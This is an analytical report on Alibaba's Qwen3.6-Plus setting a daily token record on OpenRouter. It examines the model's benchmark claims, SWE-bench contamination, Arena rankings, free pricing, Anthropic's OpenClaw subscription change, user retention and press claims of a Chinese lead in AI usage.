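The model beats Claude on one of these four tests, although the review's title says that it beats Claude on coding. Alibaba Cloud made a broader claim, of "a new state-of-the-art standard" in work ranging up to whole code repositories, but Qwen3.6-Plus scored 37.9 on NL2Repo, the chart's test of long repository tasks, while the highest-scoring rival got 43.2.

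Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, measured 73.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, according to the model's page on OpenRouter. That is 5.4 points below Alibaba's score, or 27 of the 500 problems. The agent program around a model affects how many problems it solves, so the gap does not show that Alibaba inflated its score. Alibaba used its own program, while Vals AI probably used Mini-SWE-agent, the public program behind its top results. Two outside testers differed by even more on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a later version of the command-line test, where Artificial Analysis measured 61.4 percent and Vals AI 53.2 percent.

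By February 2026, OpenAI had already stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test it published in 2024, and was asking other companies to stop too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review by OpenAI engineers of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. They found serious faults in 82 of these problems (59.4 percent), which make up about a sixth of the whole test. Some problems were graded by code that required a specific function name the problem description never mentioned. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to recite details of some problems or their fixes from memory. It did not report trying this with a Qwen model, but the problems come from public code that many companies train on.

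Qwen3.6-Plus's score of 78.8 percent in April was close to those of the best models, since the highest score OpenAI knew of in February was 80.9 percent. The score gave little evidence of how these models ranked against each other, because the gap between Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude Opus 4.5 was about ten problems, far fewer than the number with faulty tests.

Newer models soon surpassed these scores. Anthropic reported 87.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, two weeks after the Qwen release, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*. By September Claude Opus 5 had reached 97 percent in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models. At 97 percent, Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered faulty. Either its training data included many of the fixes or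 the problems were more solvable than the reviewers thought. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later reported that the best scores on that test's public problems had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

### Votes on Arena

Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. According to the China News Service report on Eastmoney, the preview of Qwen3.6-Plus ranked first on Arena among Chinese models for coding, which made Alibaba second in the world among AI developers.

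Arena's *Qwen3.6 Plus lands at #7 in Code Arena* (2026), posted on 20 April, gives the finished model 1,476 points, 16 more than the preview, and says the new score moved Alibaba up to third among labs. A lab can rank third with the seventh-best model if its rivals have several models above it. Alibaba had presumably dropped from second place earlier in April, unless the Chinese report used a different version of the ranking.

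Claude Opus 4.6 led the coding ranking on 3 April with 1,546 points, according to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*. The preview was 86 points behind. Under the standard Elo formula, 1/(1 + 10^(86/400)), users would be expected to prefer the preview's answer in about 38 percent of direct comparisons with the leader, which is a good result for a free model. Its strength was specific to coding, and the finished model came 36th in Arena's ranking for general text.

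### The choice of rivals

Alibaba's chart compared Qwen3.6-Plus with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, although Anthropic and Google had both released successors in February. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one commenter called this "clearly an attempt to deceive", and others asked why OpenAI's models were missing from the coding tests. Defenders replied that Alibaba had labelled the models clearly and had probably been finishing its own model when Claude Opus 4.6 came out. One defender preferred the older comparison because they remembered how good Opus 4.5 was and could judge the new model by it.

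Comparing Qwen3.6-Plus with last year's models made almost no difference on SWE-bench Verified. By their makers' own figures, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.6, so Qwen3.6-Plus would have trailed by about two points either way. The critics have a better case on Terminal-Bench, where Alibaba's model came first, because its lead over the older models does not show that it would beat their successors.

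### How far quality explains the surge

Good benchmark scores were not enough to produce a record. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of Qwen3.6-Plus on SWE-bench Verified, and MiniMax reported 80.2 percent for M2.5, but none had come near 1.4 trillion tokens in a day on OpenRouter. Qwen3.6-Plus had also lost most of its traffic by mid-April, though the model was just as good as before.

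Quality may still have been necessary. An agent can waste hours if its model makes mistakes, even when the tokens are free, and several free models from well-known companies attracted little use. Speed also matters, because an agent usually has to wait for each reply before its next step. ToolHalla cites tests by Qubrid, a company that offers the model, in which Qwen3.6-Plus took an average of 13.9 seconds per reply and Qwen3.5-Plus took 39.1. Over 50 steps, that would cut the waiting time from 33 minutes to 12.

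Developers were reacting to the combination of quality and price. One Hacker News commenter wrote that getting something close to Opus 4.5 for free was noteworthy, even if it was not good enough for the most critical parts of an app. Another predicted that users of cheap tokens would switch providers overnight for a slightly better model. No company gave away an equally famous but much worse model that week, so there is no direct comparison to show how much of the usage depended on quality.

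Some of the tokens may have come from the model's mistakes. A commenter in the same thread, apparently describing Qwen3.6-Plus, complained that it duplicated content in code files, detected the duplication only later and then got stuck in a loop. One complaint does not show how common the problem was.

### Launch publicity

The preview had no press release, and ToolHalla describes the researcher's post with the benchmark chart as the entire announcement. Even so, the preview was processing at least 0.6 trillion tokens a day by 1 April. Developers could have found it through that post, by word of mouth or on OpenRouter, where the listing described it as performing "at or above leading state-of-the-art models". The description of the finished model was slightly more modest, putting it "at the level of" those models.

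The official launch got more publicity and came at the end of a busy week for Alibaba. CnTechPost's *Alibaba unveils upgraded AI with video coding, voice cloning* (2026) reported that the company had released Qwen3.5-Omni, which also handles sound and video, on Monday 30 March. An image generator, Wan2.7-Image, came out the same week. Constellation Research's *Alibaba's Qwen launches new flagship LLM with Qwen 3.6-Plus* (2026) called Qwen3.6-Plus the third proprietary model of the week. China News Service described a "Qwen whirlwind" and said an even stronger model, Qwen3.6-Max, would follow soon. Caixin's *Alibaba Releases Qwen 3.6-Plus AI Model With Enhanced Coding Capabilities* (2026) presented the launch as an attempt to regain momentum in the AI race.

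On 3 April Doroshenko reported that Qwen3.6-Plus had taken first place in ten categories on LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results. At least one of the ten, MCP Atlas, is a test of outside tool use that Alibaba had run for the launch. Some of these first places may therefore have been based on Alibaba's own results.

OpenRouter's congratulatory post may have helped keep traffic high over the weekend, when the Chinese press was also reporting the record, but it came too late to have caused the record itself. OpenRouter's ranking is more likely to have contributed, since the preview was already close to the leading model by 1 April and anyone looking for a popular model could see it there.

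### Claude subscriptions and OpenClaw

Until early April, many people ran OpenClaw on a Claude subscription, which costs a fixed amount per month. An OpenClaw agent running for a whole day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of tokens at API prices, while the Max subscription cost $200 a month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026).

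Anthropic then stopped letting subscribers use their allowance in outside tools, starting with OpenClaw. Subscribers could still connect these tools to Claude, but had to pay for the extra usage or use an API key. At the API price of Claude Sonnet 4.6, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the hypothetical 50-step task from earlier would cost about $11.25 without caching, whereas it was free on Qwen3.6-Plus.

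Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was giving priority to customers of its own products and API. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its closed product and then locking out open source.

Anthropic emailed its customers about the change on the evening of Friday 3 April, and it took effect at 3 p.m. Eastern time (19:00 UTC) the next day, according to TechYes' *Anthropic openclaw claude subscription ban* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) gives the date as 5 April, probably because Cherny wrote "tomorrow" on Friday evening in the United States, when it was already Saturday in Europe.

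If the record day was 3 April, as the token counts strongly suggest, Anthropic's email about the change of terms came too late to cause the record. An email sent at 5 p.m. Eastern time would have left three hours of the UTC day, and one sent after 8 p.m. would have left none. Subscribers also had no need to switch that night, because their old terms still applied for most of Saturday.

Some OpenClaw users could have begun looking for alternatives before Anthropic changed its terms. Steinberger said he and the investor Dave Morin had persuaded Anthropic to delay the change by a week, so a few insiders knew it was coming. RoboRhythms' *Anthropic Just Blocked Claude Subscriptions on OpenClaw. What Now?* (2026) mentions a similar restriction on OpenCode and other outside coding tools in March. It is a blog post with no usage figures, but if it is right, some displaced Claude users may have been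 among the first to use the preview.

The April change affected enough people that it could have added to Qwen's traffic afterwards. The Next Web cites an estimate of more than 135,000 running OpenClaw installations. If 10,000 of their owners had moved to the free Qwen listing and each had used the full limit of 1,000 requests a day, at OpenClaw's average of about 58,000 tokens per request, they would have added 0.58 trillion tokens a day. But few people use their full limit. Anthropic also softened the change with a credit equal to one month's subscription, so many customers could wait before choosing another model. They could redeem the credit until 17 April, according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026).

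### The order of events

The table sets these events beside the combined tokens of the preview and the finished model.

| Day (UTC) | Events | Tokens, trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 31 March | Preview opens; researcher posts the benchmark chart | about 0.46 together |
| 1 April | Only the preview is available | 0.61 to 0.99 |
| 2 April | Alibaba announces the model; the finished version opens | 0.36 to 0.74 |
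| 3 April | First full day of the finished version; Anthropic's email comes around the end of the day | more than 1.4 |
| 4 and 5 April | Press reports the record; Anthropic's change takes effect | about 3 together |
| 6 and 7 April | Anthropic's change applies on both days | 1.67 together |

The launch fits the timing best. Use roughly doubled between the last days of the preview and the first full day of the finished version, then fell within days, as interest in a new product often does. Most of the rise came after 2 April, when the combined total for both versions was at most about a fifth higher than the day before. Launch publicity cannot explain the traffic on 1 April, when developers had only a free preview and its early scores to judge by.

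Anthropic's change came too late to cause a record on 3 April. It could have contributed to the high totals that weekend, but Qwen's traffic dropped by more than 40 percent on Monday and Tuesday, the first two working days under the new terms. Any OpenClaw users who had switched from Claude were too few to replace those who were leaving.

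## What the count says about users, spending and the wider market

Eastmoney's copy of the China News Service report calls Qwen3.6-Plus the model most sought after by companies and developers, and says that OpenRouter's ranking reflects real popularity in the market. Popularity here could mean that many people used the model, paid for it or kept using it, or that it handled a large part of the world's AI traffic. OpenRouter says its leaderboard does not show how many people used a model or whether they paid for it.

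### Accounts and people

OpenRouter has not published the number of accounts behind the record, but its daily limits on free requests give a rough minimum. Customers who had bought enough credits could make 1,000 free requests a day, and everyone else could make 50. The table shows how many accounts it would take to send 1.4 trillion tokens if each one used its full allowance.

| Average request, tokens | Accounts at 1,000 requests a day | Accounts at 50 requests a day |
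|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 70,000 | 1.4 million |
| 58,000 (OpenClaw's average in August) | 24,000 | 480,000 |
| 100,000 | 14,000 | 280,000 |
| 1 million | 1,400 | 28,000 |

Even the limit of 1,000 requests is an assumption, since OpenRouter exempts some accounts and endpoints. If it exempted a few very large customers, the number of accounts could be lower than the table shows. If the limits did apply, the number was probably much higher, because few people use their whole allowance. If each request used 20,000 tokens and each account made 100 requests, a tenth of the higher limit, the record would have taken 700,000 accounts.

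A promotion later in the year helps to estimate how many accounts produced the Qwen record. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna at a large discount through OpenRouter. More than 100,000 customers used them, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, and the two models processed 7.8 percent of the platform's tokens. OpenRouter was handling roughly 9 to 13 trillion tokens a day in those weeks, so the average customer used about 7 to 10 million tokens a day on the two models. At the same average, the Qwen record would have come from 140,000 to 200,000 accounts.

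That estimate could be too high or too low. The average includes days when a customer did not use the models, so use on active days was higher and fewer customers would have been enough to set the record. However, Qwen limited requests from its heaviest users, while Terra and Luna had no such limits, so the record may have required more customers. The evidence supports only a rough range of tens of thousands to several hundred thousand accounts.

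The number of accounts also differs from the number of people, because an app developer can serve thousands of users through one OpenRouter account, and one person can open several accounts to get more free allowances. Free access can also change who the users are. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming often made up more than 80 percent of the tokens of xAI's models in 2025, until late November, when other uses took a larger share. They attribute this to xAI giving a model away through consumer apps, which probably brought in many people who were not developers.

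A single customer can noticeably change OpenRouter's totals. In the online version of their study, Aubakirova and colleagues attribute a spike in the use of outside tools in May 2025 largely to "one sizable account". OpenRouter was much smaller then, and its limits on free models should have prevented a single account from having a similar effect on 3 April, unless that account was exempt.

Some researchers prefer counting requests over tokens. According to OpenRouter, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, used its request counts to measure how widely AI models had spread, citing 97.5 million requests within four weeks. Each request counts once, however long the prompt. But an agent that makes 50 requests to fix one bug is still counted 50 times, so request counts don't show the number of users either.

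### What the tokens would have cost

Alibaba and OpenRouter earned nothing from the record, although China News Service described the ranking as a count of paid tokens.

The prices Alibaba charged later can put a value on the day. If 98.3 percent of the tokens were input, as on 6 April, the value in dollars is

1,400,000 × (0.983 × input price + 0.017 × output price),

with both prices per million tokens. OpenRouter lists the model at $0.325 for input and $1.95 for output, which gives about $494,000. Customers paid an average of only $0.175 for input in practice, because cached text is cheaper, and this lowers the total to about $287,000.

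| Prices | Value of 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| Regular price, before the 35 percent discount | $760,000 |
| Listed price | $494,000 |
| Average input price that customers later paid | $287,000 |
| Listed price, with 96 percent of input cached | about $110,000 |

The last row uses the cache rate of the bug-fixing agent in *Beyond Accuracy*. Nobody has published the cache rate for 3 April, so the real value could be anywhere in the lower half of the table.

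The split between input and output tokens matters just as much. Vantage, a tracker that converts OpenRouter's token counts into dollars, assumes that 80 percent of tokens are input when it has no data on a model's actual split. At the same listed prices, the record would be worth $910,000 under that assumption, nearly twice the figure with the split from 6 April.

None of these amounts is revenue that Alibaba lost, because developers use a free model for some tasks they wouldn't pay to run. At the listed prices, the paid listing's tokens for a week in early June were worth less than a third of the record day's tokens.

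The OpenAI promotion shows that token use can grow much faster than spending even when a model is not free. For most of the promotion, Luna cost 90 percent less than at its launch and Terra 60 percent less. Luna's daily tokens rose to 13.8 times their earlier level and Terra's to 5.6 times. Spending, calculated as tokens multiplied by price, rose by only about 40 percent for Luna and somewhat more than doubled for Terra. Both increases were slightly larger than this because the discounts were smaller for the first three days. OpenAI released Sol on the same day as the other two models and kept it at full price. Its tokens grew by only 11 percent, so the price cuts probably caused most of the rise in Luna's and Terra's tokens.

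*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how demand on OpenRouter responds to price, using daily price differences between companies that sell the same model. A 1 percent price cut increased token use by slightly more than 1 percent, so spending barely changed. Customers can easily switch between sellers of the same model, so demand for AI models as a whole should respond less to price.

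Aubakirova and colleagues found a much weaker relationship when they compared different models. A 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. They conclude that demand responds little to price, but their comparison hides some of the effect of price, because better models tend to cost more and their quality attracts users anyway. Neither study can predict how much people will use a model when it is free.

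Qwen's share of spending on OpenRouter on the record day would have been much smaller than its share of tokens. Sacra estimates that OpenRouter's annualized revenue was $50 million in March. If OpenRouter kept about 5 percent of what customers spent, they were spending about $1 billion a year, or $2.7 million a day. Qwen's tokens, worth $287,000, would be about a tenth of that daily spending, compared with an estimated 32 percent of the day's tokens. At $8 per million tokens, Codesota's estimate of the average price for Anthropic's models, $287,000 would buy only about 36 billion tokens.

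Researchers who study this market often exclude free tokens. Demirer and colleagues excluded free requests from some of their analyses. Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of a chart of programming use by provider because it had given its model away for a time. In that chart, Anthropic had more than 60 percent of spending on programming for most of the period.

### Whether users stayed

Retention is the share of users who come back. Analysts usually measure it by cohort, a group of users who started at the same time. If 1,000 people first used a model in June and 400 of them used it in November, the June cohort's retention after five months is 40 percent. Tracking each cohort separately keeps new users from hiding the loss of earlier ones.

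Aubakirova and colleagues applied this method to leading models on OpenRouter. They grouped users by the month they first used a model, then checked how many used it in each later month. Users who skipped a month were included again when they returned, so a cohort's retention could rise as well as fall.

Most cohorts shrank quickly. The main exceptions were people who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 or Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, about 40 percent of whom were still active after five months. *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect* (Aubakirova, 2025) instead reports, from the same data, almost 35 percent for Gemini after five months and roughly 40 percent for Claude after four. Tunguz (2025) concluded from the study that most models lose 60 to 70 percent of their users within the first month.

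The study explains the exceptions by comparing them to Cinderella's slipper. Some developers have a task that no existing model can handle. When a new model can, they build their software around it and have little reason to leave. People who arrive later are more often just trying the model out. This fits the charts, but people who adopt a model at its release may also be more committed users, and those who start later have less time before a newer model gives them a reason to switch. The study does not separate these explanations.

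A model can process many tokens without retaining many users. Gemini 2.0 Flash kept few users from any cohort, yet it processed about 70 percent as many tokens as Claude Sonnet 4, one of the most used models in the study. DeepSeek's models were also very popular without a stable core of early users. Some of their users left and came back a few months later, which the study interprets as users returning after they tried the alternatives.

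Qwen3.6-Plus's tokens per day fell by 96 percent between the record weekend and early June. OpenRouter has not published retention figures for the model, so the share of users who left is unknown. Many could have stayed and used it sparingly once they had to pay, or nearly all could have left except for a few large customers.

In the six days after the discounts on Terra and Luna ended, only about 32 percent of the promotion's customers were still using the models, and 18 percent were using them at least as much as before. Daily tokens were nevertheless 38 percent higher than during the promotion. OpenRouter attributed the increase mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. Customers who first tried the models after the promotion may also have contributed, since the token figure includes them.

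Those percentages are hard to compare with the monthly ones. A six-day window can miss people who use a model every few weeks, so the true retention may be higher than 32 percent. But OpenRouter also dropped "churned accounts" from its analysis. If these were customers who had left the platform, the published figure is too high. Prices also did not return to their original level after the promotion, because OpenAI had cut Luna's list price by 80 percent while it was running.

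For Qwen, the best test would be to count how many people who used either free listing sent paid requests in May. The study's calendar months would need adjusting because the preview opened on 30 March, so someone who tried it on 31 March and again on 1 April would count as having returned the next month. An April cohort would also mix people who started on the free listing with people who started on the paid one.

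Demirer and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how companies treat new models. In their data on individual firms using Microsoft's Azure cloud up to June 2025, about half of the firms used more than one model in a month, twice the share two years earlier, but most of those sent over 90 percent of their traffic to a single model. The researchers conclude that firms mostly use additional models as experiments. In Fradkin's earlier study, by contrast, coding agents such as Cline had several heavily used models, but an agent's total combines thousands of users who may each have a favorite.

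### OpenRouter's part of the market

Most AI use never passes through OpenRouter. Its figures leave out people who use chat apps, direct customers of the AI companies, companies with contracts through a cloud provider, and anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware. Demirer and colleagues describe OpenRouter's customers as disproportionately young and startup-oriented, and warn against treating its market shares as global. Azure's AI service processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, about as many as OpenRouter handled in all of 2025.

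The table compares the record with several larger totals. The percentages only show relative size, because the Qwen tokens are included in OpenRouter's total but not in OpenAI's or Google's.

| Total | Period | Trillion tokens a day | 1.4 trillion as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, all models | Week to 5 April 2026 | 3.9 | 36% |
| OpenAI's API | October 2025 | 8.6 | 16% |
| Google's models, direct API use | Early 2026 | 23 | 6% |
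| Google, all AI products and interfaces | Autumn 2025 | about 43 | 3% |
| China, official total | March 2026 | 140 | 1% |

The Chinese figure comes from the country's National Data Administration, as reported by The Manila Times, and is up from 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024. It is a daily average over a month, while the Qwen figure is for one exceptional day. In the same article, Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences attributes the growth partly to models built into shopping platforms, social media and public services. OpenRouter handles little of that traffic. OpenRouter lists Alibaba's international cloud business as the provider of Qwen3.6-Plus, so the Chinese total may not include any of the record's tokens. Still, OpenRouter's traffic for the whole release week was only about a fifth of China's for one average day.

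Google's direct API figure is the closest to OpenRouter's kind of traffic. Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) reports more than 16 billion tokens a minute for Google's own models, or 23 trillion a day. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reports about 22 billion a minute, or nearly 32 trillion a day. That increase in daily traffic is larger than OpenRouter's entire daily traffic at the time of the record. The totals may overlap slightly, because OpenRouter forwards some requests to Google. They also count each company's own kind of token, and Google does not say how much of its API use is free.

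What a company counts affects its total even more than its tokenizer does. Google's total for all its AI products was 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month in October 2025, about three times the rate of its API customers, who used 10 billion a minute that quarter. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that the larger number mostly reflects computing effort and is a poor measure of real use or practical value. The same objection applies to OpenRouter's totals, because repeated prompts make up most of an agent's tokens.

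OpenRouter's share of spending was smaller still in mid-2025, the only period with usable figures for both the platform and the market. Sacra estimated that customers were spending at an annual rate of just over $100 million on OpenRouter in May 2025. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which Demirer and colleagues cite, put companies' spending on generative AI through APIs at $8.4 billion in the middle of that year. These figures give OpenRouter a share of about 1.2 percent. Its share of company spending was probably a little lower, because some of its customers are hobbyists, whom Menlo's figure does not cover.

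OpenRouter's share had probably risen by the time of the record. Spending on OpenRouter grew about tenfold between May 2025 and March 2026, to roughly $1 billion a year. Menlo's total grew 2.4-fold in the first half of 2025. At that rate, it would have reached about $31 billion by March 2026, and OpenRouter's share would have been around 3 percent. This estimate extrapolates from a single half-year and could easily be off by a factor of two.

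Qwen3.6-Plus had no share of API spending through OpenRouter on its record day, because the tokens were free. If they would otherwise have been worth a tenth of a day's spending on OpenRouter, and OpenRouter had about 3 percent of all API spending, the model's share that day would have been about 0.3 percent.

### Switching and capacity

The record is good evidence that developers will quickly try a new model. The preview was processing more than 600 billion tokens a day by its third day, and the finished model had almost a third of OpenRouter's tokens on its first full day. Developers had to configure their agents to use the model and trust it with at least some of their work.

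This readiness to switch also makes leading positions short-lived. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February of that year, according to Demirer and colleagues. A leading model typically kept first place for only a few months. Some customers, however, hardly switch. OpenRouter recently asked in its data newsletter why some people were still using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025.

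Users can try a new model without using their old ones less. Demirer and colleagues found that xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 succeeded without immediately taking traffic from other models. Most of Qwen's free tokens also seem to have been additional use. After discounts on Terra and Luna, the two models gained 7.1 percentage points of OpenRouter's tokens, about three quarters of it from other companies' share. OpenRouter presents this as displacement, but most of those companies were processing more tokens than before. Their share fell largely because the total had grown, so the figures do not show that many customers left them.

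The record also shows that Alibaba could serve a heavy load at short notice. It was the only provider, so its computers handled all 1.4 trillion tokens, an average of 16 million a second. About 275,000 of those 16 million were output, if the split between input and output was the same as on 6 April. OpenRouter currently measures the model's output speed at 52 tokens a second. At that speed, Alibaba would have been generating about 5,300 replies at once, on average, and more at busy times.

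The token count includes requests that Alibaba processed but not those it turned away, and no figures for errors or waiting times on the record day are available, so it is unclear how well Alibaba handled the demand. The count also doesn't show how much computing was done, which depends partly on how much of the input came from the cache.

The load averaged just under a billion tokens a minute, which was modest by the standards of the largest companies. Google's API customers were using more than 16 billion a minute. But computing capacity was scarce that year, and even Google told investors in the summer that it was "supply constrained". Alibaba had enough spare capacity to give away a day's worth of tokens that would later have cost several hundred thousand dollars, and it kept up a similar volume through the weekend.

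## The record as evidence of a Chinese lead

On Monday 6 April, three days after the probable record day, National Business Daily calculated from OpenRouter's figures that Chinese models had processed 12.96 trillion tokens in the week of 30 March to 5 April, compared with 3.03 trillion for American models. By its count, this was the fifth straight week with China ahead. Global Times opened with the national comparison and cited the Qwen record as an example: "The trend was also reflected at the model level".

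Tokens were already a matter of national pride in China before the record. In March the head of China's National Data Administration, Liu Liehong, presented an official Chinese word for them, *ciyuan*. Fortune (2026) reported China's lead on OpenRouter alongside the agency's figure of 140 trillion tokens a day. A China Daily article on China Services Info interpreted the lead as a sign of a growing token economy in China, but noted that OpenRouter's users are largely overseas developers.

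### How the national totals are calculated

The Chinese and American totals add up to 16 trillion tokens, but OpenRouter processed 27 trillion that week. The other 11 trillion, or 41 percent, are in neither total because National Business Daily sorted only the top-ranked models by country. GMT8 Press kept the qualification "among the listed AI large models", but Global Times dropped it, so its readers could easily mistake the 3.03 trillion for all American use on the platform.

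The weekly total for Chinese models counts only those in OpenRouter's top nine. Wallstreetcn's *For three consecutive weeks, the usage of domestic models has surpassed* (2026) describes this method for a week in March, when five of the top nine models were Chinese. The figures for 13 to 19 April confirm it, since Coinlive gives 1.28, 1.15, 1.05 and 0.961 trillion tokens for the four Chinese models in the top nine, which add up to exactly the Chinese total of 4.441 trillion.

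Despite this problem, Chinese models almost certainly led in the record week. Even if all 11 trillion unassigned tokens went to Chinese or American models, Chinese models needed only 0.54 trillion of them, or 5 percent, to be ahead overall. They very likely reached that share because the platform had dozens of smaller Chinese models.

The two free Qwen listings contributed 6.24 trillion tokens, or 48 percent of the Chinese total. Step 3.5 Flash, also free, probably added between 1.2 and 1.5 trillion, so nearly 60 percent of the Chinese total came from free models.

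Without the Qwen listings, the Chinese models on the list still had 6.72 trillion tokens, more than twice the American figure. But China's lead across the whole platform would be uncertain, because Chinese models would have needed a third of the unassigned tokens to stay ahead.

### The broken streak

Chinese models first overtook American ones on OpenRouter in February, according to Sinolytics, a consultancy specializing in China. They then lost the lead, and the streak that National Business Daily was counting in April began in the week of 2 March. The table shows the totals for the listed models, in trillions of tokens. Several totals are calculated from growth rates reported in the press.

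| Week, 2026 | Chinese | American | Free Qwen3.6-Plus, included in the Chinese total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 March | 4.19 | 3.63 | not yet available |
| 9 to 15 March | 4.69 | 3.29 | not yet available |
| 16 to 22 March | 7.36 | 2.95 | not yet available |
| 23 to 29 March | 9.86 | 3.01 | not yet available |
| 30 March to 5 April | 12.96 | 3.03 | 6.24 |
| 6 to 12 April | 5.83 | 4.07 | 1.7 to 3.5 |
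| 13 to 19 April | 4.44 | 4.91 | none |
| 20 to 26 April | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The Chinese lead predates Qwen3.6-Plus. Li reported in *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week* that the listed Chinese models already had more than three times as many tokens as the American ones in the week before the preview appeared. Two weeks earlier, the margin was much thinner and also depended on a free model, Step 3.5 Flash. In *中国AI大模型调用量连续两周超越美国！神秘模型Hunter Alpha上榜*, 宋 (2026) put that model's usage at 1.34 trillion tokens. Without it, the Chinese total for 9 to 15 March would have been 3.35 trillion, almost equal to the American one.

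China led for a sixth week and then fell behind in the week of 13 to 19 April. *Thousand-fold surge in two years* (2026), a *People's Daily* article that a government website posted on 15 April, had just called the lead "no fleeting spike, but a sustained trend".

The break closely matches the end of free Qwen access. The free listing lost most of its traffic by about 9 April, and the Chinese total for 6 to 12 April was 7.1 trillion tokens lower than the week before. Qwen accounted for between two fifths and two thirds of that fall, and Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro accounted for much of the rest. The following week the Chinese total fell by another 1.4 trillion. Qwen dropping out of the top nine was enough to explain all of this second fall, since the free listing had processed at least 1.67 trillion tokens the week before.

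China would still have kept a narrow lead if the American total had not risen by 0.84 trillion tokens. Some of that rise may not have been new use, because an American model may have taken the place Qwen left on the list when it dropped out of the top nine.

It is also unclear whether American models overtook Chinese ones. The gap was less than half a trillion tokens, while 11.3 trillion of that week's 20.6 trillion were unassigned. If Chinese models had more than about 52 percent of the unassigned tokens, they were still ahead.

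No split is available for 20 to 26 April, but later counts show that Chinese models did not lead that week by National Business Daily's method. 宋 (2026), in *中国AI大模型调用量连续六周超美国，全球前五中占四席*, counts the week of 1 to 7 June as the sixth in a row with a Chinese lead, so that streak began on 27 April and is separate from the earlier one. The counts of 20 weeks to 13 September and 30 weeks to 22 November start on the same date.

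The second streak also began with a Chinese model at the top. Tencent's Hy3 preview led the ranking in early May with 2.15 trillion weekly tokens, while it was still free. Unlike Qwen3.6-Plus, it kept its traffic. It had 2.94 trillion tokens in the first week of June, when National Business Daily listed it without the "(free)" label it gives other models.

### The lead without Qwen3.6-Plus

By June the Chinese lead no longer depended on Qwen3.6-Plus, which was processing about 0.38 trillion tokens a week. DeepSeek V4 Flash, Hy3 preview, MiniMax M3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 took the top four places in the week of 1 to 7 June, with a combined 11.3 trillion tokens. None of the four had the "(free)" label.

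Free models remained important for some weeks. The finished version of Tencent's Hy3 accounted for almost a third of the Chinese total in the week ending 19 July, though Chinese models would still have led comfortably without it.

| Week, 2026 | Chinese, trillion tokens | American, trillion tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March to 5 April | 12.96 | 3.03 | 4.3 |
| 1 to 7 June | 14.19 | 3.20 | 4.4 |
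| 22 to 28 June | 20.39 | 4.25 | 4.8 |
| 13 to 19 July | 36.1 | 7.28 | 5.0 |
| 20 to 26 July | 33.0 | 2.34 | 14.1 |
| 3 to 9 August | 34.25 | 9.17 | 3.7 |
| 7 to 13 September | 61.2 | 21.8 | 2.8 |
| 16 to 22 November | 111.16 | 19.21 | 5.8 |

The ratio of 14.1 in late July is mostly an effect of the method. 东方财富网's *14.1倍领先！中国AI大模型周调用量领跑全球* (2026) reported that the American total had fallen by 68 percent in a week and that only one American model was left on the list. Unassigned tokens rose by 3.9 trillion in the same week, which would account for most of the American loss of 4.9 trillion. The American models had probably slipped below ninth place and kept most of their users. Two weeks later, with OpenAI selling GPT-5.6 Luna at a discount, the American total had almost quadrupled.

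Anonymous models cause a different error. China Daily's *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026) left Space Bunny Alpha out of both countries' totals in late September, although the model processed about as many tokens as all the listed American models together. If MiniMax made it, the Chinese figure of 62.2 trillion was too low.

The Chinese lead is smaller when measured by shares of the whole platform's traffic, which avoid the problem of the short list. *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%* (宋, 2026) cites the research group Exponential View, which found that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 33 percent of traffic in June, down from 72 percent a year earlier. A third of that month's traffic is about 15 trillion tokens a week, compared with the list's total of 4.25 trillion for all American models. Chinese models therefore had at most about twice the American volume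 in June, compared with 4.8 times in the table.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs put the Chinese share at about 69 percent in mid-September, according to 董 in *72%的Token消耗却仅占27%的支出*. Even if every other token came from an American model, the Chinese lead was again a little over two to one. The lead was real and lasted, but press reports usually overstated its size. 界面's *中国AI大模型周调用量领跑全球，占据全球三分之二市场份额* (2026) also overstated its reach by presenting a share of about two thirds on OpenRouter as two thirds of the global market.

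### Demand, prices and revenue

The Beijing researcher Wang Peng gave Global Times the fullest case that the lead reflects real demand. Wang points to the models built into Chinese platforms, to low prices and free access, which bring in more users, and to agents, which multiply the number of tokens used. Wang believes all this rests on China's advantages in computing power, energy supply and cheap deployment, with large clusters of data centers planned together with the electricity system.

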